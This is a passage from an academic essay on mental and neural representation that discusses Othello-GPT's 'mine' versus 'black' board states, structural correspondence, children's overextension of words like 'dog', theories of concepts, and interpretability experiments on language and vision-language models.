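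But some glosses are better than others, and not only because of our interests. "Begins with S" correctly predicts that removing the S direction from unit 1085 will disrupt the model's answer for "short". The same gloss on unit 6510 wrongly predicts that the unit will respond to "short". Both predictions depend on facts about the model and the autoencoder. Egan's view is most plausible where such facts don't decide between glosses, as may be true of "fly" and "food" for the frog, or of two ways of dividing up the same plane. The facts settle more for the first-letter direction, because we can say what varies with the letter, what the model does with it, and which proposed vehicle fails on which word.

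## Board squares in a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers could find the direction for a word's first letter because they already knew which property to look for. In a network trained on Othello, researchers first looked for "black" and "white" discs, but a later team found that "mine" and "yours" describe the network's states better. At any point in a game, both pairs of labels sort the discs into the same two groups, so the case tests whether evidence about how a network uses a state can solve a grain problem.

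### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so the disc on a square can change colour many times during a game.

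In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C5, C4, D3". Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. Nobody gave the network the rules, showed it a board or told it that C4 and C5 are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

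The network trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain this accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, a network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

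Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations x at each layer. The linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where W is a table of weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for "black", "white" and "empty". It was wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. The nonlinear probe, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), is itself a small network with one more layer than the linear probe. It was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer of Othello-GPT. When Othello-GPT was given random weights, the nonlinear probe was wrong on about 25% of squares, which suggests that it wasn't simply working out the board on its own.

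To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one disc changed, and α sets the size of the step. The test compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's top N predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the edited network's averaged 0.12. For boards that no legal game could reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

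An edited state also misrepresents the game, because the moves already played determine where every disc is. The board states therefore meet the three criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding: they carry information, the network uses them, and they can misrepresent. Meeting these criteria does not settle what the states represent.

### One square over two turns

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) returned to the version trained on random games and changed the probe's labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a linear probe that used black and white as labels.

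The first two moves of a game show how the labels differ. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, D4 and E5 hold black discs, and D5 and E4 hold white ones. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps the disc on D4 and turns it white.

| Last move | Player to move | Disc on D5 | Disc on D4 | To make D5 white, an edit must push its state towards |
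|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | "mine" |
| White plays C4 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | "yours" |

D5 keeps its colour and changes from "yours" to "mine". D4 changes colour and remains "yours".

A little algebra shows why the first linear probe failed. Suppose the activations contain a value m, which is +1 if the disc on D5 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a value t, which is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1. A linear probe can only compute a score such as am + bt + c and answer "black" when the score is positive. In the two cases where the disc is black, the scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. In the two cases where it is white, the scores are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. To be right every time, the probe would need 2c to be both positive and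 not positive, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer that lets it compute m × t, so it can recover the colour.

The 75% figure fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colours at random would be right about 76% of the time.

The edits also distinguish the labels "mine" and "yours" from "black" and "white". After White's reply, Black has five legal moves: B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If D5 were white, only C3 and E3 would be legal, so pushing D5's state towards "yours" should remove the other three. One turn earlier, it is White's turn, so making the same disc white means pushing its state towards "mine", which should raise White's legal moves from three to five. A direction that stood for "white" would produce the expected change on both turns.

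Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. One addition was enough, whereas Li and colleagues had needed repeated adjustments. Nanda and colleagues also found components that take input only from the current player's earlier moves and others that take input only from the opponent's, which suggests that the network computes ownership directly.

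### Why "mine" is the better label

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move ("mine") and which belong to the opponent ("yours"). For example, D3 is legal if it is empty, D4 is "yours" and D5 is "mine". If the discs are described by colour, the same condition needs one rule for Black's turn and another for White's. The later layers have to predict legal moves, so a board state that labels discs "mine" or "yours" is in the form they need.

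The nonlinear probe shows that the activations also carry information about colour. If information alone determined content, there would be no reason to choose between "mine" and a colour label, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. The way the network uses the information gives a reason to choose "mine". The frog's behaviour gave no such reason to choose between "fly" and "food", because snapping at flies and snapping at food were the same behaviour.

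A sceptic could reply that the preference for linear probes comes from the researchers. Nanda and colleagues consider a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but the force depends on the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for that network. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. The example also suggests a less subjective answer, which is to look at what the next step of the calculation depends on. In Othello-GPT the next step computes weighted sums, so a piece's owner, which a weighted sum can extract, is easier to use than its colour, which a weighted sum can't.

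The experiments narrow the content to a small group of equivalent descriptions, of which "mine" is the most convenient. For example, "mine" always applies to the same discs as "able to close a trap for the player about to move", because any of that player's discs can close a trap if the other discs are in the right places. No edit could change one without changing the other.

### A board or a collection of local rules?

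The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work to support the view that language models "build world models", and he connected such models with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) quotes him and replies that the evidence supports a claim about this network's use of board states in Othello, and that calling this a "world model" adds nothing to the claim.

Later work has also made the board model look less tidy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond to a specific pattern, such as a certain diagonal, that makes a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues (2024) described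 a neuron in an earlier layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

Singh and colleagues tested the rules by switching neurons off. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two patterns, A and B, that would each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for A. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when A made it legal, and by 0.031 when only B did. For the 48 squares furthest from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with A and 0.76% with only B. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the network usually keep the move's probability up.

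These results aren't separate evidence for "mine" over "black", because Singh and colleagues labelled the squares for the trees only as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The results also don't cover how the network turns discs over. *Exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* describes that process with rules that apply when a run of "mine" discs in some direction on the board ends at a "yours" disc. Nanda and colleagues found a separate direction in the network's activations for discs that the last move turned over. Subtracting it changed the predicted moves much as changing a disc's owner did, though less reliably.

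Local rules are evidence against the claim that the network has one general method for working out the board, but weaker evidence against the claim that it has a state for D5. A neuron that checks whether D3 is empty, D4 is "yours" and D5 is "mine" still needs the states for all three squares, however the earlier layers computed them. On Millikan's theory, content depends on how a consumer uses the state, and on Shea's it depends on how the state helps to explain success, so neither theory requires the calculation to be elegant.

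Predictions that bypass the board are a more serious problem. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common as the board filled up. A simpler method may be good enough when there are fewer empty squares, because each is more likely to be a legal move. But edits to the board still worked after move 30, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both methods, and D5's state explains only the predictions that depend on it.

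The board state is also not confined to a single layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations passed between layers to scratch paper, on which several layers write the board and several read it. Editing the activations at one layer has some effect, but editing them at several works better. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. This looks like the ability to correct one's own mistakes, which Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require for representation, but it might only be the effect of unedited information from earlier moves.

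The basic finding holds in other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and report recovering the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy by a method that needs no labelled examples. The models' features for the board were also very similar to one another.

### Which board?

So far, "the board" has been ambiguous. The network's state for D5 might stand for a square on a physical board, part of an abstract game, or a property of the list of moves. The first two differ when a player makes a mistake. Suppose a player forgets to turn over the physical disc on D4 after White plays C4. The disc is still black, but by the rules it should be white. If the network is given the moves and its state for D4 is "yours", that state is false of the physical square but true of the game.

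The version that Nanda and colleagues studied learned only from program-generated games, so its training involved no physical board. The championship version more plausibly refers to real squares. Records of matches between people connect it to those squares, as guidebooks connect the Golden Gate Bridge feature to the bridge.

Some properties of the move list, such as its order, are easy to rule out as what the probed states represent. The moves C5, C6, D6 lead to the same position as D6, C6, C5, so a state for the contents of a square would be the same after both lists, but a state that recorded the order of the moves would differ. The probes identify the contents of the squares almost perfectly in games they were not fitted to, so they must give the same reading for nearly all such pairs.

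But the list of moves also has the property "leads to a position in which D5 is mine". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves and the fixed rules together determine a unique board. So in every possible game, the list has this property exactly when D5 is "mine". Ogden and Richards would probably say that the fact about the list and the state of the game aren't rival contents. If they are rivals, Shea's theory slightly favors the state of the game. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, however they got there, so the state of the game explains a correct prediction more directly than a fact about the list does.

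A further difficulty for the bridge feature was that training rewarded the model for matching what writers said, even when they were wrong. Random Othello games don't have this problem. The program that generated them chose among the legal moves without any strategy, so a network predicts the next move as well as possible by identifying exactly which moves are legal. The program also had to keep track of the discs to determine the legal moves. Its record of the board in the computer's memory therefore helped to cause the moves on the list, although there was no physical board.

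The input format probably isn't responsible for the hidden state either. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares Othello with Rayworld, a simulated world in which a model normally reads and predicts frames as lists of numbers. Training a Rayworld model to read tokens and predict probabilities, as Othello-GPT does, changed the trained probes' scores by at most 0.013.

### Content from matching structures

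Many philosophers think that some states represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does with a city. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines a structural correspondence as a way of pairing inner states with outer things so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. For example, rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The connections between cells match the distances between places, and a rat may use these connections to plan a route.

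In Othello-GPT, the theory pairs 64 states with 64 squares. Squares that lie in a line, such as D3, D4 and D5, correspond to states that the later layers combine to predict whether a move is legal. Beckmann and Queloz compare the discovery to finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of one's own game. The theory is attractive because the network never had to encounter a board: the match between states and squares establishes what the states refer to, as the smell of dinner did for the dog.

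Li and colleagues found a more literal match when they plotted the direction of each square's probe and joined the directions of neighbouring squares. The result looked somewhat like the board's grid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with random weights produced a jumbled version of the grid, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the distances in the plot. Its later layers do use information about which squares lie in a line.

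The standard objection, raised by the mathematician Max Newman in 1928, is that a structure can be matched to any set with enough members. If we assign one of 64 teaspoons to each square and call two spoons "neighbours" when their squares are neighbours, the network's states match the spoons as well as they match the board. We can refuse to count such invented relations, but in Othello the problem also arises with only real ones. If we turn the board through 180 degrees, C5 becomes F4, A1 becomes H8, and the four starting discs look the same as before. Every legal game becomes another legal game. So the network's state for A1 fits H8 just as well, provided that we reassign all the other states in the same way.

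Training can't remove this ambiguity. If the program had printed "H8" for every A1, "F4" for every C5 and so on, the random games would have had the same statistics. Only the human convention for naming squares connects "A1" with one corner of a real board rather than the opposite corner, and that convention wasn't in the network's training data.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that matching structures can contribute to reference, but only together with causes and history. Williams requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relations among its states, and that its success depend on how well the structure matches. The first requirement rules out irrelevant matches, such as one between the colours of someone's neurons and objects in the room. The second rules out matches that make no difference to success. The distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity might happen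 to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

Othello-GPT does well on both requirements if the structure is that of the game. Edits to its activations show that later layers respond to the squares' states, and a false state leads to moves that are illegal in the actual game. Physical boards and the teaspoons fail the second requirement for the version trained on random games, since its success never depended on them.

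The rotated board is then no longer a problem. In Othello as an abstract game, only a corner's relations to the other squares and to the word "A1" make it A1. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that structure alone might be enough for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning lies entirely in their relations to other expressions. The squares of an abstract game are arguably similar, but dogs and bridges are more than their places in a structure.

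For the network's states to refer to real squares, its success would have to depend on a physical board. This would happen if engineers connected the network to a robot and continued its training on games with real discs. How the robot matched words to squares would then determine which corner the state for A1 stood for.

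## A child who calls foxes dogs: what it takes to have a concept

Unlike Othello-GPT, a child learning to talk hears adults name real things while the child is looking at them. But a two-year-old who knows the word "dog" may still use it for a fox. Psychologists call this kind of mistake overextension. Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020), in *A computational theory of child overextension*, report that it typically occurs between the ages of 1 and 2.5.

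A child who calls a fox a dog raises the same question as the dog-head neuron that responds to a fox. Perhaps "dog" means something broader to the child than to adults, or perhaps it means the same thing and the child has misapplied it. But a child can give us more evidence than a neuron. We can ask the child to find a dog, or teach the child a fact about dogs and see which other animals they apply it to. Many psychologists and philosophers have abilities like these in mind when they say that someone has the concept of a dog. This is a stronger claim than that some state in the person's head refers to dogs.

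### What children say and what they understand

Ferreira Pinto and Xu describe three explanations of overextension from earlier research. The child's concepts may be immature, so that dogs and foxes fall under a single concept. The child may realise that the animal isn't a dog but have no better word for it. Or the child may know the word "fox" and fail to retrieve it. Only the first explanation gives the child's word a broad meaning. That explanation doesn't fit a child in one of Leslie Rescorla's diary studies, who consistently picked out strawberries on hearing "strawberry" but still called them "apple".

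Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, compared the two abilities in 99 children, in groups with average ages of 1 year 9 months and 2 years 3 months. They asked the children to find a dog, a cat or a cow among puppets, and recorded which puppet the children preferred to look at. On some trials one puppet matched the word, and on others none did. The table uses an imaginary version of the experiment with a fox to show why both kinds of trial are useful. Each cell shows where a child who hears "dog" should look.

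| If "dog" means | A dog and a cow | A fox and a cow | A fox and a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | the dog | no preference | no preference |
| a dog or a fox | the dog | the fox | the fox |
| any four-legged animal | no preference | no preference | the fox |

When one of the real puppets matched the word, children of both ages preferred it. When none matched, the children showed no preference on hearing "dog" or "cat", but they did on hearing "cow". The results were the same whether or not a child had previously overextended words in speech. Naigles and Gelman conclude that children's speech is a poor guide to what their words mean to them.

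The results for "dog" fit the first row of the table best. The result for "cow" could mean that the children understood the word too broadly, but they may also have chosen the most cow-like thing available, as an adult who asks for a hammer might accept a heavy spanner. The lack of a preference is weaker evidence than a preference, because children who looked in opposite directions could also produce a group average near zero.

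Where children look is also an imperfect measure of what they take a word to refer to. In *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers*, Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira (2025) found that toddlers look at unnamed objects that are merely related to the named one. A toddler who looks at a lead on hearing "dog" needn't think the lead is a dog. Weaver and Saffran (2025) found that infants' looking on a trial was related to caregivers' reports about both the spoken word and the word for the other object. A child may therefore find the dog partly by knowing that the other animal is a cow.

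These findings complicate the evidence from younger children. *The Limits of Infants’ Early Word Learning* describes a study by Bergelson and Aslin (2017) of infants between 12 and 20 months. It reports that the one-year-olds looked at a foot about equally whether they heard "foot" or "sock", and that the difference in looking grew during the second year. The youngest infants may have had one broad meaning for both words, or two meanings and a strong association between feet and socks.

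Ferreira Pinto and Xu built a model in which the same similarities produce both the errors in speech and the better comprehension. In speech, the probability of choosing a word is proportional to the similarity between the thing in view and what the word normally stands for, multiplied by how often children hear the word. In comprehension, only similarity counts. Suppose that a fox has a similarity of 1 to foxes and 0.2 to dogs, and that the child hears "dog" 19 times for every "fox". When the child names a fox, "dog" scores 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and "fox" scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the child will say "dog" 79% of the time. Shown a fox and a dog and asked to find the fox, the same child will choose correctly 83% of the time (1 ÷ 1.2).

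They tested the model on 236 overextensions from earlier studies. It combined three measures of similarity, based on category (biological or otherwise), appearance and association. The child's actual word was among the model's top five choices in 55% of cases, compared with 12% for a model that used only word frequency. The measure of appearance came from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so a network's activations helped predict which errors children make. But the model assumes that "dog" stands for dogs, so it explains how a child whose word means "dog" could still call a fox a dog, but not why the word has that meaning.

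### How far a new fact spreads

Children's inferences are another kind of evidence. Gelman (1988), in *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, taught children facts such as "This apple has pectin inside", then asked whether the same was true of other apples, a banana and a stereo. An experimenter could likewise tell the child who calls foxes dogs that a certain dog has something unfamiliar inside, then ask whether another dog, a fox and a chair have it too.

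If the child applies the fact to the second dog and not to the fox, the child distinguishes dogs from foxes despite using one word for both. If the child applies it to the fox too, the result is harder to interpret, because many facts about the insides of dogs are also true of foxes, and an adult might well extend them to foxes. The experimenter should therefore include an animal that is as similar to a dog as the fox is but that the child never calls "dog". If the child extends the fact to the fox much more readily than to this other animal, the child probably puts dogs and foxes in one category.

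The experimenter must also avoid naming the fox. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) describes an experiment in which children saw an animal that looked like a bat but heard it called a bird. When asked what properties it had, they relied on the name and gave those of a bird. If an adult called the fox a dog, a child might attribute a dog's insides to it just because of the name.

Correcting the child can also help show what "dog" means to them. If it means "dog or fox", learning that the animal is a fox gives the child no reason to stop calling it a dog. If the child does stop, that counts in favour of the narrower meaning, though the child may stop because young children tend to assume that a thing has only one name. No single response rules out every broad meaning, but several responses together can exclude many candidates, whereas the frog's snap fits "fly" and "food" equally well.

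### Definitions, examples and theories

The oldest view of concepts is that having one means knowing a definition, a set of conditions that all members of the category meet and nothing else does. The view works best for words such as "uncle". *Logical word learning* presents a computer model that learns kinship words by combining simple rules. Within five examples, it applies "uncle" to everyone in the parents' generation. After 14 examples it applies the word only to the men, and after about 33 it uses the word much as an adult does. But several rules still fit those examples, and the model needs about 45 examples to find the one that works in every family. On this view, children apply a word too broadly when their definition of it is incomplete.

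A definition fixes reference only if its parts already refer. "Parent's brother" picks out uncles for someone who can already think about parents and brothers, and that ability needs its own explanation. Dogs are also hard to define, because a hairless, three-legged dog that can't bark is still a dog.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. On the prototype view, a concept is a summary of typical members, while on the exemplar view it is a store of remembered instances. On both views, having the concept of a dog means being able to sort things by their similarity to the summary or the memories. Weaver, Zettersten and Saffran (2024) discuss an account of this kind, on which infants' first words may cover only familiar, typical examples. If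 so, what "dog" covers for an infant would depend heavily on the family pet.

Similarity alone doesn't determine which animals count as dogs. If a poodle has a similarity of 0.6 to a child's prototype and a fox has 0.7, no cutoff includes the poodle and excludes the fox. The exemplar view has the same problem that the turquoise vase raised for Ogden and Richards. If someone once called a fox a dog and the child remembers it, we need a reason to count that label as a mistake. Both views presuppose an answer to what the concept refers to.

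Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain what makes a category coherent. They pointed out that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and that the list of properties they share could go on indefinitely. Something must determine which properties count. Murphy and Medin proposed that a person's theories do this, where a theory is any body of knowledge about how things work and why. Ogden and Richards had left open which properties count when they wrote that an expectation resembles earlier thoughts "in certain respects".

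The psychologist Susan Carey used the idea to explain how children's concepts develop. In one experiment in her *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), four-year-olds who learned that people have a certain organ often inferred that dogs have it too, but those who learned that dogs have it seldom inferred that people do. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparison with people, and that their concept of an animal changes when they later acquire a theory of biology. In *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology* (1998), Johnson and Carey therefore distinguished changing a concept from merely adding facts to it, and used separate sets of questions to test for each.

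A theory consists of concepts, so it can't explain from scratch how any of them refers, but it can help settle what a particular concept refers to. Gelman, Coley and colleagues (1998), in *Beyond Labeling*, report that by the age of two and a half children assume that members of a category share underlying similarities that aren't obvious. A child might use "dog" for whatever has the same inner nature as the animals that people have called dogs. A fox would then fall outside the child's concept, even if the child couldn't tell it from a dog, because its biology is different. Hidden natures can help settle what animal concepts refer to, but not what a concept like "lawnmower" refers to.

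### Fodor's simple concepts

Fodor rejected all these views in *Concepts* (1998). He thought having the concept of a dog requires no particular beliefs about dogs, or even the concept of an animal. A person has the concept if one of their mental states stands in the right lawful relation to the property of being a dog, and other things cause that state only because dogs do. Two people can therefore both have the concept even if one of them thinks dogs are robots.

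Fodor's theory fixes reference directly, because a concept is of dogs in virtue of its relation to dogs. Its weakness is that a state might have this relation and do almost nothing else. But Fodor also required concepts to be constituents of thoughts, which rules out a mere detector. The same concept has to occur in the thought that the dog is hungry and in the thought that nobody has fed the dog. He used this requirement against prototypes as well. A typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so prototypes don't combine the way concepts do.

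### Thoughts that share their parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that having a concept requires being able to recombine it with others. Under his generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. For instance, a child who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep must be able to think that the dog is asleep. Evans required that a single ability, the ability to think about the dog, help to explain all the child's thoughts about the dog, but he didn't require a separate symbol in the head for each part of a thought.

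The constraint presupposes that the parts already stand for something. If the child's "dog" meant "dog or fox", the child could combine it with "hungry" and "asleep" just as freely.

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) ties each concept to particular inferences or judgements. Someone has the concept of conjunction, for example, if they find it compelling, without further reason, to infer "A and B" from the two separate thoughts, and to infer each of those thoughts from "A and B". The possession condition for a colour concept involves experience, such as being ready to judge that something is red when it looks red in good light. Peacocke adds the rule that a concept refers to whatever makes these judgements and inferences correct. This rule fixes reference, provided that the possession condition doesn't already mention what the thinker refers to. It is easiest to apply to logic.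 For "dog", it is hard to write a condition strict enough to exclude foxes without crediting the thinker with expert knowledge.

Edouard Machery doubted that the psychological theories were rivals. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009) he argued that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories of the same category, that these three bodies of knowledge have little in common, and that psychologists should therefore stop using the word "concept". He also argued that philosophers and psychologists have been answering different questions. Philosophers ask how anyone can think about dogs at all, while psychologists ask how people sort dogs from other things and reason about them. If he is right, this difference would help explain why so many of the psychological views presuppose reference.

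Shea's account of concepts in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) draws on both traditions. In Shea's view, concepts connect the mind's special-purpose systems, such as those for vision or for predicting how objects move, with its general ability to combine ideas deliberately. Someone who wonders whether a dog would fit in a suitcase can use the two concepts to recall what she knows about the shapes, imagine one inside the other, and draw a conclusion that she can combine with other thoughts. This account describes what concepts do in thinking, but it largely leaves the question of what they refer to to a theory of content, such as Shea's own, which appeals to success at a task.

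By comparison, Ogden and Richards's "idea of green" requires only a disposition, formed by past uses of the word, that refers to a class of similar things. The person doesn't need a definition of green or a theory of colour. A child saying its first word could have such an idea, and so could the chicken that avoids striped caterpillars.

Ogden and Richards allow only combined references to be false, so their theory implies that the child is wrong about the fox only if the child can combine the idea of a dog with a reference to the thing in view. Evans also requires that the child be able to use each part in other combinations.

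### Typical dogs in activation space

Networks have some of the statistical structure that prototype and exemplar theories describe. Researchers often test for it by measuring distances in activation space, on the assumption that typical members lie close to the centre of their category. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that the result depends on choices such as which layer to use and how to represent the category. Suppose a model places a beagle at 4, a collie at 5 and a chihuahua at 9 along some direction, and the word "dog" at 3. If the average position of the three animals, 6, represents the category, the collie is the most typical dog. If the word represents it, the beagle is the most typical.

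A single feature's activation might also reflect typicality. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds strongly to text about the bridge and more weakly to some text about similar bridges. But absorption can leave a "dog" unit inactive on beagles, however typical they are. Nobody would describe a person's concept of a dog as having that kind of gap.

Tests on whole models avoid that problem. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested ten small vision-language models on photographs from 1,222 categories. It used five photographs per category and asked four questions about each, one naming the right category and three naming wrong ones. For a photograph of an aardvark, the questions were whether it showed an aardvark, a cougar, a panda or stained glass. The best model answered all 20 questions correctly for 66% of the categories. It rejected a randomly chosen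 wrong category on all five photographs 97.5% of the time, but only 77.5% of the time when the wrong category was one that people judge similar to the right one.

A model that accepts "cougar" for an aardvark resembles the child who calls a fox a dog, and its mistake is as hard to explain. The model may represent the animals as one kind, or it may distinguish them and answer "yes" too readily. Shah and colleagues note that a tendency to answer "yes" can distort comparisons with people. LLaVA-1.5 7B, one of the weaker models, may have had this tendency. It was right on 97.5% of categories when the correct answer was "yes", but on only 78% when the correct answer was "no" and the wrong category was chosen at random.

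### Inferences about kinds

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested property inference. For example, they told a model that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have "the T9 hormone", then showed it a picture of a bear and asked whether this bear has it. They used only the two models that had passed earlier tests on the words "all" and "some". Both were most likely to answer yes after "all bears", less likely after "bears", and least likely after "some bears". Four-year-old children and adults show the same order.

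The models also seemed to group the statements by meaning. In the middle layers of the larger model, activations for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears" and separate from those for "some bears" and "certain bears". So the difference in answers doesn't come simply from different wording. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether these activations cause the answers.

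The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of concept possession, because every question was about another member of the same category. The models had to judge how far a statement about bears applies to a bear, but never whether it applies to a wolf. Gelman's experiment with the apple, the banana and the stereo tested where a category stops, and we would need such a test to tell "dog" from "dog or fox". One could easily combine the two designs by telling the model that dogs have the hormone, then asking about a beagle, a fox and an animal that is as dog-like as the fox but that the model never confuses with a dog.

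Statements about kinds usually allow exceptions, and a thinker with a concept of dogs should be able to reason with such statements. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of this reasoning. In one pattern, the premises are that dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. It is reasonable to conclude that Fido is hairy, even though he has an unusual number of legs. Several leading models did well on many patterns, but most models either treated statements about kinds as true without exception or failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from one that follows with certainty.

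Taking "dogs have four legs" as a strict rule would imply that Fido isn't a dog. On the theory view, that would be a serious failure, because people who have the concept should understand why a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are less clear about today's systems. Performance also depended on how Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked. When they had the models reason step by step, accuracy fell by 11% on average among those that had scored above 75% without doing so. Because the failures depend on the instructions, they look more like trouble applying knowledge than like the lack of a concept, but the successes are also less secure evidence of having one.

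### Do features recombine?

The swapping experiments give the best evidence on Evans's constraint. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, its features for capitals worked with the new state. If the model had stored "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single unit, there would have been no separate Texas features to replace.

In another experiment in the same study, the researchers gave Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small". When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Each part could change while the other stayed the same, which is close to what the constraint requires.

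These experiments cover very few combinations. A model needs 500 answers to handle 10 questions about each of 50 states. It could combine 60 reusable parts, store 500 separate associations, or use parts for the common cases and associations for the rest. Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin suggests a mixture. A proper test of the constraint would be to check whether the swap still works for a state and a question that seldom occur together in the training text.

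Othello-GPT shows a difference between free combination and reuse. The edits that produced impossible boards showed that it can handle new arrangements of the squares, but the probes found one "mine" direction for D5 and another for A1. The network might have 64 separate states of the form "this square is mine" and no single ability to think of something as mine. The components that Nanda and colleagues found for the current player's moves could be a common source for all 64 states. Evans would ask whether that source helps to explain each of them.

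The same network comes close to meeting Peacocke's conditions. If its states for D3, D4 and D5 are "empty", "yours" and "mine", it predicts that D3 is legal without any intermediate step that could count as a reason. On Peacocke's rule, "mine" refers to whatever makes such predictions correct, which is ownership by the player to move. But Peacocke was describing thinkers who make judgements and can see that one follows from another. A network that only predicts moves may meet the formal part of his conditions without judging anything.

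Shani argues the opposite, noting that nothing in a language model's design requires its features to combine systematically. Shani also cites 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues, in which models often relied on memorised patterns and did worse as problems required more combination. Training can produce abilities that nobody designed, so the lack of a design requirement isn't evidence that models lack the ability. The poor performance is better evidence, but it comes from older models. It could also reflect difficulty keeping track of many steps, which people have too, rather than a lack of reusable parts.

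### Available to the rest of the system

On Shea's account, a concept has to be available for many kinds of thinking, so recombination in one task is not enough. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. Psychologists use the term "global workspace" for a store whose contents are available to many processes at once. If a representation of dogs can reach such a workspace, the model could use it to answer a question about dogs, to compare a dog with a suitcase or to report what it is thinking of.

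This would distinguish an early detector for the texture of fur, which might affect only the next few layers, from a representation of dogs that the model can put into words, which would have a wider role. On Shea's view, the second is a much better candidate for a concept. We can't tell what a state refers to just from its wide availability, since a state that means "dog or fox" could be just as available as one that means "dog". But wide availability gives us more chances to find out, because each further use of the state is another case where the two meanings could have different consequences.

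### Who would have the concept?

We say that a child, not a group of brain cells, has the concept of a dog. The cells may be the vehicle of the concept, but it is the child who thinks about dogs. Likewise, if anything in these cases has a concept, it is the whole model, and a feature is at most the vehicle.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested property inference in whole models but didn't show which internal states were responsible. Templeton and colleagues identified features and their effects but didn't test whether a model uses them to extend a new fact from one dog to another. Shah and colleagues argue that a match with human behaviour doesn't by itself identify the mechanism, because two systems can solve the same task by different methods.

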